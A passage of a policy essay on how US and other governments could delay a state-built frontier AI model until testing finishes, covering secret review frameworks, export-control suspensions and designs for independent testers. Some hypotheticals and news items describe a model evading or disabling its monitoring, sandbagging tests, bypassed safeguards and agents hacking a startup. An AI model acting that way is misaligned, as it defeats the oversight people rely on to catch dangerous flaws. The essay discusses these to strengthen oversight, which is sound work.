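Before the order, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but both the May draft and the final order rule out anything similar. Nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves all the powers agencies already hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the order.

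Suppose the Energy Department trained a frontier model and the president wanted to unveil it on the Fourth of July. The order doesn't specify whether a government department counts as a developer. If a department does count, the NSA could ask to test the model, but its director serves under the president, who could shorten the review or sign another order. Outsiders couldn't sue to enforce the review, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

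An older federal rule, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo M-25-21, comes closer to covering the government's own models. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it. But each agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements with a written explanation, and the memo doesn't cover national security systems. The memo might delay a chatbot that decides on disability benefits, but a flagship AGI model would probably fall under the national security exception.

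### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for these reviews. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House wouldn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was finished. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials also told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

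Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials didn't let attendees scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely on memory. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published it.

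Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models, which is an odd gap for safety because developers can't recall them. A state laboratory that planned to publish a model's weights at a summit would apparently face no review, even if the model were very good at hacking.

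During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. These rules would be useful in a state project, where staff might otherwise start using a model months before its launch. The reported framework also involves various administration officials. A leader would find it harder to pressure all of them than a single office, but it isn't clear that any one official could stop a release by refusing to approve it.

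Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testers usually want a near-final version, but if they find a serious flaw in one, the developer has little time left to fix it.

One reasonable argument for keeping part of the framework secret is that a developer that knew the exact threshold for hacking ability could train a model to score just below it and avoid review. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know who reviews a model, how long they take or what happens if the model does badly. The vaccine criteria that the FDA published in 2020 contained nothing that would help a company cheat.

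Critics who normally disagree about regulation dislike the secrecy. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". He may be right about companies that need the government's goodwill. For the government's own model, the secrecy is a bigger problem than the regulatory burden, because outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had skipped their own review.

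### How the government slowed two private releases

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order applied to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

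The Commerce Department used export controls, which let it require a licence before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

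It isn't clear that the law covers this. Customers who use Fable 5 over the internet receive only its answers, not the model, so the department has to explain what it is controlling. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that some answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped somebody build a controlled item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the letter targeted the models, not their answers, and named no such item. It adds that answers the model hasn't yet written are only "potential access", which the Commerce Department's export bureau has said is not a release of technology.

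The head of that bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore make two frontier models unavailable on the day its letter arrived. That speed is useful if criminals are already exploiting a weakness. A procedure with notice and a hearing might have left the models available for weeks.

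Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in a statute. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company thought the order might result from a "misunderstanding" over flaws in Fable 5. Forlini writes that the government later worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. This could mean that the concern was justified, but Anthropic had a strong reason to cooperate either way.

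OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the limited preview that the government had requested. There is no public sign that OpenAI received an order like the one given to Anthropic, and it may have welcomed the extra testing. But it had just seen a rival lose its two best models, and would probably have been wary of refusing the request.

These episodes show that the US government can delay a private model, with or without a formal order, but not that anyone could delay the government's own model. In that case, the same officials would be deciding whether to delay a release their president wanted.

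The discretion could also help a favoured release. Suppose testers find the same weakness in a company's model and in one the president will unveil next week. The Commerce Department could demand a licence for the company's model and do nothing about the president's. If a favoured company needed a licence, the department could grant it the same day. Since the government hasn't published the standard it applies, outsiders would struggle to show that it had treated the two models differently. In the racing model, officials could give one developer an advantage by reviewing its rivals more slowly.

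### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks whether the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

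The accord is voluntary, and it doesn't set one testing method or create a government-appointed auditor. If a company built a model for the government, its board committee might still refuse to hand over a version that had failed a test. The directors would then have to weigh their promise against an angry customer that can also restrict the company's other products. A national laboratory might have no corporate board, and the accord doesn't commit the president to anything similar for federal projects.

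Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force five days later, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Officials expect it to leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Its charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to hacks and other incidents under existing legal powers. The charter also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It can advise the president to delay a launch but can't overrule him.

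The Force has 120 days to report. If that period began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report would be due on 1 February 2027. But Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, writes that it began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which makes the due date 12 February. Neither date is firm, because the Force can continue its work for longer if necessary.

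Some members of the Force have reasons to favour speed, and none has a job that is clearly to argue for waiting. Pete Hegseth, whose Pentagon wants to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of public release, is a member. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will work on how laboratories warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Sacks will lead a study of AI risks. These members could still heed a warning, since the Pentagon would be among the first to suffer if a faulty model reached its networks.

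Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that AI companies are responsible if their products hack other people's websites. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says the Force is considering mandatory incident reporting, though without "holding people back". This could help the public a great deal if the law also covers federal laboratories and someone outside the project receives the reports. It would reveal accidents during testing but wouldn't by itself stop a release.

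The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate investigations and set enforcement priorities, and prosecutors may have to notify it before opening an AI case. It targets criminals, foreign states and companies that misuse AI. Prosecutors could investigate a contractor that lied about its test results, but they are unlikely to act against a launch ordered by the president, to whom the attorney general reports. The memo that created the task force also gives them no power to review such a launch.

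### What Congress and the courts could do

Only Congress could give someone outside the president's control the power to delay a federal model. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Its co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, has criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional backing, Hindustan Times reports. Whether a law covered government projects would depend largely on how it defined a developer. If it named only companies, a national laboratory could still release any model its superiors approved.

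Voters elected Democratic majorities to Congress in November 2026, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration. A committee can demand documents and question testers in public. This raises the leader's expected share of the blame if something goes wrong, which makes waiting more attractive in the stopping model, though it doesn't legally stop a launch. The pressure works only if the committee knows about the project in time.

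Congress can also refuse to fund a deployment until testing is complete. But the president can veto a spending bill, and a project may already have enough money to launch. The missile defence case suggests that a legal testing requirement may not be enough either, since the Pentagon fielded its first interceptors even though Congress had kept the testing law in place.

A court could delay a release if a judge found that an agency had broken a statute. Without a statute that requires testing, plaintiffs would have little to sue over. They would also have to show that the launch was likely to harm them in particular, which is hard when no outsider has tested the model. The government would probably also argue that the evidence was classified.

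### Laws outside Washington

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Its first version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but lawmakers later removed the ban. Illinois has also legislated on AI. According to Axios, these state laws wouldn't have covered what happened at Hugging Face.

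None of these laws could delay a model that the federal government built and released itself. Under the US Constitution, a state can't regulate federal operations unless Congress allows it. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. States can more easily regulate a company that builds a model under a federal contract, because contractors usually have to follow state laws that apply equally to everyone. California could fine such a company for failing to publish a required safety document. The threat of a fine might lead the company's lawyers to insist on finishing the document, but the state couldn't stop the government from using the model.

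Britain's AI Security Institute is an official testing body with expertise, but it isn't a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and its staff work in a government department under a minister. If a prime minister wanted to launch a British model at a summit, the Institute could test it and recommend a delay, but the government could ignore the advice or not ask for it at all. Unlike an American company facing the Commerce Department, though, the Institute's scientists could resign without losing a business, and a public resignation just before a summit would embarrass the government.

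China checks many models before release. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions. State-owned companies that launch public chatbots must also file, so the regulator could delay a careless launch by a provincial government or a state firm. But much of the assessment concerns political and other unacceptable content, not whether a model can evade human control. The rules also exclude models not offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a military system. And because the Cyberspace Administration is an office of the Communist Party, it seems very unlikely to block a launch that the party's leaders had scheduled.

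The EU AI Act gives an outside body the best chance of delaying a government's model. It excludes AI systems whose use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", but its definition of a provider includes public authorities. If a member state launched a general-purpose model for citizens on its national day, the Act would apply even if the army used the same model. The developer would have to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and the Commission could demand information, test the model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

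The Commission doesn't approve models before release, however. Developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a certain amount of training computation, so it would often hear about a large project before the launch. It could then warn the government, but most of its legal powers would be more useful after the national day. A government could also keep the model for internal use, where the Act applies much less clearly, or claim that the model was for national security. EU courts could eventually reject that claim if ordinary citizens were using the model, but they would be unlikely to do so in the six weeks before a summit.

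## Giving testers the power to stop a release

Congress could make it harder for a president to release a federal AI model before testing is finished. The table compares five ways to do this by who would have to approve a project, who could dismiss the approvers, who would pay them, and what a leader would lose by going ahead without their approval.

| Design | Who must say yes | Who can dismiss the testers | Who pays them | What an override costs the leader |
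|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, such as the Pentagon's test office | Nobody outside the chain of command | The president | The department | A critical report to Congress |
| Technical authority inside the agency, as at NASA | The authority, unless the head of the agency overrules it | The head of the agency | Headquarters, not the project | A dispute on the record |
| Outside regulator | The regulator | The president, but only for misconduct or neglect | A fund that lasts several years | An open exemption, dismissal or change of rules |
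| Written override | The testers, or the leader in writing | Depends on where the testers work | Depends on where the testers work | A signature, stated reasons and notice to the legislature |
| Several refusals | Everyone who holds something the project needs | A different person for each | Several separate budgets | Replacing or compelling each of them |

### An adviser who can report but not block

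Congress created the position of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at the Pentagon in 1983, after scandals over failed weapons, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The president can dismiss the director, but must tell both houses of Congress why.

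*Title 10* of the U.S. Code gives the director more influence than most advisers have. The armed forces can't start operational testing of a major weapon until the director has approved the test plan in writing, including its funding. The manufacturer's staff generally can't help run the tests, and computer simulation alone doesn't count. The director then reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works in combat. New weapons are first made in a limited early run, called low-rate production. The Pentagon can't make its final decision to go beyond that stage until the defence secretary and the congressional defence committees have the director's report. The committees must receive the same text as the secretary, so officials can't soften it on the way.

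But the report doesn't have to be favourable. The secretary can order full production immediately after reading that a weapon doesn't work. The law also lets the department put a weapon into use before the director has reported on it, as it did with missile interceptors in 2004. Since 2006 the director has had to report "as soon as practicable" after such a decision.

This gap would be much larger for an AI model. A weapon that does badly in its tests has usually reached only a few units by the time the Pentagon decides on full production, but a department with enough computers could run thousands of copies of a model on the first day. A similar law for AI would have to require the report before anybody outside the test team used the model.

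An adviser also needs staff. On 27 May 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He also put its senior executives on leave, ordered its contractor support to end within seven days and chose a navy official, Carroll Quade, as acting director. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a total of 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, but Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's figure as 126, of which 106 were filled. On these figures, the order cut about two thirds to three quarters of the civilian posts.

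Hegseth wrote that the office did redundant work that the law didn't require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. GAO found that the cuts did streamline some processes. The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly through cancellations and mergers. But going from 106 civilians to 30 would still raise the average load from 2.5 programmes each to almost six. Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now oversaw kinds of weapons they didn't know enough about. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) and other critics in Congress, the office also lost access for about two months to test data managed by a contractor, the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses. It may take years to learn whether the cuts let a faulty weapon through, because a fault that nobody tested for appears only when the weapon is used.

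Hegseth did all this without changing the test law. In response, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job and asked the office to explain the effects of the cuts within 60 days. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the explanation hadn't arrived by May. By 31 July, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. A law to protect AI testers would therefore need to set a minimum staff and budget as well as a duty to report.

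It would also have to specify which projects it covers. The Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons lies outside the test office's formal mandate, and in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track projects. GAO was concerned that the armed forces might be using that route to avoid tests. It also found that the office lacked secure workspace, which testers of a classified AI model would need even to read the results.

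The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a comparable adviser for frontier AI. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Under the proposal, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as those at MITRE and MIT, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

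This would make the review of a company's model more credible, but it would take some extra time. It would help less with a model that the Pentagon itself wanted, because the Pentagon would be paying the assessor. One of the centres named in the proposal belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that lost its work for the test office in 2025. Someone else, perhaps Congress's audit office, would need to pay the assessors of a government project.

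### A separate technical authority

NASA gives some of its engineers and safety staff the power to veto decisions. The arrangement dates back to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. The shuttle broke up on re-entry after foam had damaged its wing at launch, and all seven astronauts died. NASA had been hurrying to meet its own deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching the last piece of the International Space Station's core. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the accident board, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

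The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended creating an independent engineering authority. Only this authority could grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly when it doesn't meet a technical standard. It would also check separately that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

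The board also wanted this authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. This power mattered because foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. An AI project makes the same kind of decision when a model tries to get around its monitoring and someone has to record the attempt as a serious violation or a known quirk.

NASA adopted a version of the idea. According to SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed the changes said they moved technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that technical authority starts with the Administrator, the head of the agency, who delegates it to the chief engineer, the head of safety and others. These officials are not paid by the projects they oversee.

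Suppose an AI project copied this system and required its safeguards to stop 99% of attacks. Two weeks before a summit, tests show that they stop only 95%. The project manager can't waive the requirement and has to ask the technical authority, which refuses. Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, the manager could accept the refusal or appeal. An appeal would rise one level at a time through both chains of command until one side gave way or the head of the agency decided. Other staff who disagree can file a formal dissent, which may also reach the head of the agency, and NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) says they should be able to do so "without retribution or suppression".

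The main benefit is that bad news can reach the leader by a second route. In the earlier example, managers withheld half of the testers' findings, and a 5.6% risk of a serious flaw remained after 90 days of testing. If a second reporting chain also withheld half, but independently of the first, three quarters of the findings would reach the leader and the risk would fall to 3.2%.

However, the two chains meet at the top. Under NASA's (2023) governance rules, the associate administrator oversees both the programmes and the technical authorities, and works under an Administrator who answers to the president. So although the technical authority can stop a project manager, it can't stop a president who has persuaded the Administrator.

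The delays to Artemis II, NASA's plan to send four astronauts around the Moon, are weak evidence about this arrangement, though they are sometimes useful as an example of caution. Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis Program Hits Another Delay* reported that in December 2024 NASA moved the flight from September 2025 to April 2026. The heat shield had worn away unexpectedly on an earlier flight without a crew, and NASA worked out why with the help of an independent review team. It isn't clear what part the technical authorities played. The leaders who announced the delay were about to leave office with the outgoing president, and they told SpaceNews and other reporters that waiting for their successors would only have lost more time. They had little to gain from a launch in September 2025, so their decision doesn't show what would have happened under a president who wanted one.

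The later decision to fly with the same heat shield design is a harder case. Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that experts and former astronauts disagreed about whether it was safe enough. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, a critic who attended a meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January recalls that the new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, began by declaring the decision final. This is one side's account, and NASA may have heard the technical objections earlier. Scientific American reported that a helium problem in the rocket then ruled out a March launch. Many rocket faults prevent a launch by themselves, but an AI model starts up normally even when its safeguards are only half tested.

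Boeing's Starliner capsule, built for NASA, provides clearer evidence that a technical authority can't remove schedule pressure. In 2024, its thrusters failed on its first crewed flight. Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, the investigators also found that NASA's commercial crew programme had put Boeing's success ahead of technical rigour. NASA did bring the capsule home empty after studying flight data and running ground tests, so it could still choose the cautious option once the danger was obvious.

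NASA reported that in February 2026 its safety advisers listed technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, they said it needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. The Columbia board asked for much the same independence in 2003.

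### A regulator whose approval the project needs

Congress could make it illegal to deploy a powerful AI model until an outside regulator approved it, even if the government had built the model. Several commissioners with staggered terms might run the regulator, so one president couldn't quickly replace them all. The regulator would also need money that a president couldn't cut off in the year of a launch. The Pentagon's test law makes each weapons programme pay for its own tests, which spares the testers from bargaining for funds, but a programme that overspends has less left for testing. A separate fund that Congress fills for several years at a time would avoid both problems.

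A president could still use an exemption to get around the regulator, for instance by calling an AI launch a "research preview", much as the government classed the test reactors of 2026 as research. To prevent this, the law would have to define deployment by who can use the model and which networks it can reach, regardless of its label. A national security exemption is harder to avoid, but Congress could limit it to use on closed military networks.

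A president could also fire the officials who block a release. By law, a president may remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but Trump fired Christopher Hanson in 2025 anyway. That May, the Supreme Court let him keep members of two other independent agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued. A commissioner who won such a case a year later would be too late to hold up a release timed for the summit.

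The law's rule for vacancies could matter more than the protection against dismissal. If a model counts as approved when the commissioners don't rule within 60 days, a president can clear it by firing them. If the law instead bans release until a majority of Senate-confirmed commissioners approve, firing them makes the launch harder. But that rule also lets a president block a rival company's model by leaving the seats empty, so Congress might apply it only to government projects.

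A president could also press the regulator to change its rules, as the Energy Department changed its reactor safety orders. Congress could require the regulator to publish any change and apply it only to models that arrive at least 90 days later. The FDA found it easier to keep its vaccine standard in 2020 once the public had seen it.

Many people will object that voters elected the president, not the testers. A president who delays a useful system, or releases a dangerous one, may lose the next election, while a commissioner with a fixed term keeps the job. It is also partly a political question whether protecting hospitals from hackers now is worth some risk of misuse later, and testing experience doesn't qualify anyone to settle it for the whole country.

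Defenders can reply that Congress, which would have passed the law, is elected too. Elections are also a poor check on a secret project or on a president who can't run again, and they come too late if the government has already published a model's weights. These replies are most convincing when testers decide only whether the model met published standards. The objection gets stronger the more freely a regulator can weigh national benefits against risks.

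Regulators can also misuse a veto. Commissioners from one party might keep asking a president from the other for more tests until after an election, or approve a friendly contractor's model while holding up a competitor's. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to finalize its tests before training ends, decide within a set time after receiving the results, and publish its reasons. A technical panel could hear appeals quickly. A regulator could still choose biased standards at the start, but critics would have months to challenge them.

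The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, stops short of this design. Under the bill, the Energy Department would evaluate advanced AI systems. Developers would be barred from deploying their systems unless they took part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations, but their systems wouldn't have to pass the evaluation. The department also runs the Genesis Mission, so its evaluators might one day have to judge a model that their own secretary had promised to the president.

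### An override that somebody has to sign

A law could let an elected leader overrule the testers only by signing an order that names the model, lists the tests it hasn't passed and gives the reasons for releasing it anyway. The legislature would receive the order and the testers' statement before the release. The Pentagon's test law already has a similar requirement for a smaller matter. The director can waive a rule against hiring advisers who worked on the weapon, but only by explaining in writing how they will stay impartial, and the department's inspector general reviews every waiver.

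The override answers much of the objection about accountability, since the elected leader still decides and voters can find out who made the decision. It also helps when a delay might benefit a rival. Suppose intelligence officers learn that a hostile state is about to attack hospital networks, and the government's unfinished model could find the weaknesses first. A regulator might take weeks to approve the model, but a leader could sign an override in an afternoon. A leader could invent such a threat before a summit, but investigators could later check the written reason.

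In the stopping model, the leader was 2.4 units better off launching on day 30 than waiting until day 90. If criticism for signing an override imposed a penalty of 3 units, the leader would wait. In a real emergency, launching early might benefit the public by 100 units instead of 10. The leader would then gain 11.4 units from launching, more than the penalty, and would sign, which would also be best for the public. A moderate penalty can therefore discourage a bad override without preventing a good one. But if there were no emergency and the political bonus were 20 units instead of 5, the leader would gain 17.4 units from launching and would sign for political benefit.

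A signature may also make it harder to escape blame. The leader in that example bore a tenth of any harm. If signing raised that share to a fifth, waiting would be slightly better for the leader even if the override itself carried no penalty.

Secrecy makes all of this harder, but American law on covert action offers a model. The president must approve each covert operation in a written finding, which can't authorise something that has already happened. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The intelligence committees normally receive the finding, but for the most sensitive operations the president can limit it to eight congressional leaders from both parties.

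For a classified AI project, the testers would write a short statement of what they hadn't finished and how large they thought the remaining risk was. The leader would sign the override, and the eight members would receive both documents, perhaps three days before the launch. The members would need at least one cleared technical adviser from outside the project, since few politicians could judge a test of sandbagging. An inspector general would check that the version in use was the one the override covered. The government could also publish the number of overrides each year without naming the models, so that the public would at least know if the number rose.

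Notifying the eight members wouldn't let them block the launch themselves, though, and describing it in public would be a serious breach. They could object privately or try to cut the project's funds later. A president might not tell them at all. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding on secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them.

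One safeguard would be to require the testers to send their statement to Congress themselves, rather than through the president. The project's computers could also block any copying of the model to outside networks until two officials from different branches of government had entered a code confirming that Congress had the documents. Engineers with enough access might get around this lock, but only by knowingly breaking the law.

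### Several people who can refuse

A government could also give several groups that don't share a superior the power to refuse a release. Suppose three groups examine every model, and each refuses 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones. If any one refusal is enough, they stop 97% of the dangerous models but 27% of the safe ones. If two must refuse, they stop 78% of the dangerous models and only 3% of the safe ones. Requiring two refusals also makes it harder for one hostile group to block a launch out of spite. But these figures assume the groups judge independently. If all three rely on the same summary from the project, they may all miss the same flaw.

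A group's refusal matters only if the project needs something the group holds, as the government needed the vaccine makers' trial data in 2020. A contractor that trained an AI model might keep the weights on its own computers until it had completed an agreed set of tests. The government could try to use emergency production laws to make the contractor hand over the weights, or threaten its other contracts, but both would take time and attract attention. Many contractors would probably give in. A government that wanted a real check would have to put the right to refuse in the contract before anyone had chosen a launch date.

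Allied testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are harder for a president to dismiss because they don't work for the US government. But a president could leave them out of the testing, and Britain might keep quiet about a bad result to protect its intelligence ties. It might also exaggerate a danger if it wanted time to catch up. An ally has much more influence if the launch is at a summit on its territory or the model will run in its data centres.

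Whistleblowers can't block a launch themselves, but they can report problems to someone who might. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people at AI companies who report serious dangers or security weaknesses. Staff on a classified government project would rely mainly on the whistleblower laws for intelligence employees. Under those laws, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint looks credible, and the head of the agency then has seven more to send it to Congress. If a tester learned two weeks before a summit that the project had skipped its safeguard tests and reported it immediately, Congress might not receive the complaint until a week after the summit.

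## Setting dates and stages so that testing can finish

Giving testers a veto usually takes a new law. A government can change its own schedule much sooner, and the leader still makes the final decision on release. Most ways of changing the schedule have been tried in drug trials, engineering or AI companies, and each is easy to get around if the details are wrong.

### A serious finding twelve days before a summit

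Suppose a state project freezes its model six weeks before a summit and needs ten weeks to test it. On day 30, a monitoring program stops working during a test. The model may have disabled it, or the test software may have crashed.

In the stopping model, a project that goes 30 days without a finding still has a 4.3% chance of a serious flaw, so about 43 of 1,000 such projects have one. If an event like this occurs in half of those 43 and in one in 20 of the others, it occurs in about 70 projects, of which about 22 are flawed. The event therefore raises the risk from 4.3% to 31%, but the alarm is still more likely to be false than real.

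Follow-up tests might take 25 days, which is how long OpenAI needed to settle a similar doubt. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August and reached its conclusion about Astra on 1 September. The answer would then arrive on day 55, 13 days after the summit. If the follow-up tests catch a real flaw 95% of the time, and neither they nor the rest of the ten weeks reveal anything, the risk falls to 0.7%.

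The leader in the earlier example, who bore a tenth of any harm, would wait after such a finding, because launching at the summit would bring that leader at most 6 units of benefit and about 31 units of extra expected harm. But a leader who bore only a hundredth of the harm would launch, since doing so would bring about 5 units of benefit and 3 of extra expected harm.

The table shows what each arrangement would mean for this summit. The 0.7% figure applies only if the follow-up finds nothing. If it confirms the flaw, the project has to repair the model first.

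| Arrangement | Announced at the summit | Deployed that day | Who decides | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed launch date | The launch | The model, to everyone | The leader | 31% |
| Event-based schedule | That testing continues | Nothing | Testers report a pass, then the leader sets a date | 0.7% |
| Minimum testing period | The earliest possible launch, four weeks later | Nothing | The leader, from day 70 | 0.7% if the testers use the time, 31% if they only wait |
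| Published pass criteria | That one result is unresolved | Nothing | Testers apply the criteria, and the leader accepts or openly ignores the result | 0.7%, plus any danger the criteria leave out |
| Reserve of testing time | The launch, if the follow-up is clean | A version frozen four weeks earlier | The head of testing spends the reserve, and the leader approves the launch | 0.7% |
| Staged release | Access for a first group, if the finding allows it | At most, the model for vetted users | The leader, at each step | 31%, but for fewer users |
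| No deployment at summits | A demonstration or research result | Nothing | The leader, after the summit | Very little that day, 31% if the leader launches the next |
| Substitute announcement | An older model or another project | At most, a model that has already passed | The leader picks the announcement | That of the older model |
| Internal use while the public waits | That officials already use the model | The model, inside government | The leader or a minister | 31%, with access to sensitive systems |

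### Setting the date after the tests

Under an event-based schedule, the government might promise to launch the model four weeks after it passes its safety tests, without naming a date. Clinical trials often work this way. Pfizer, for example, tied the first efficacy check of its vaccine to a set number of Covid cases rather than a date.

OpenAI did something similar with the large training run it held back in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) made the restart depend on more evidence of safe behaviour and gave no date. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes". OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the wait and estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20%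 as much computing power as the work being monitored.

An event-based schedule works only if nobody has already promised to release the model at a particular occasion. A leader can also defeat the schedule by privately telling the project's director that a pass before the summit would be welcome. Keeping the list of named tests public makes it harder for the director to respond by dropping one.

A minimum testing period is simpler to check. The period starts when the project freezes the model and restarts if anyone changes it. (The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are a maximum.) On the first day, testers can record a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the hash is different on launch day, the project is about to release a different model from the one it tested.

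The restart can backfire. If the follow-up confirms the flaw on day 55 and retraining takes two weeks, a full restart puts the earliest launch almost 14 weeks after the summit. An engineer who notices a small fault in week nine has a good reason to leave it alone, because fixing it would add ten weeks. A better rule would repeat only the tests whose results a change could affect, and let the testers choose them. OpenAI's European commitments come close to this. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says the company must revise its safety reports if further training changes what a model can do.

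A restart can also be fairly quick. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to train new versions from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, though it isn't clear how much of that time OpenAI spent on testing.

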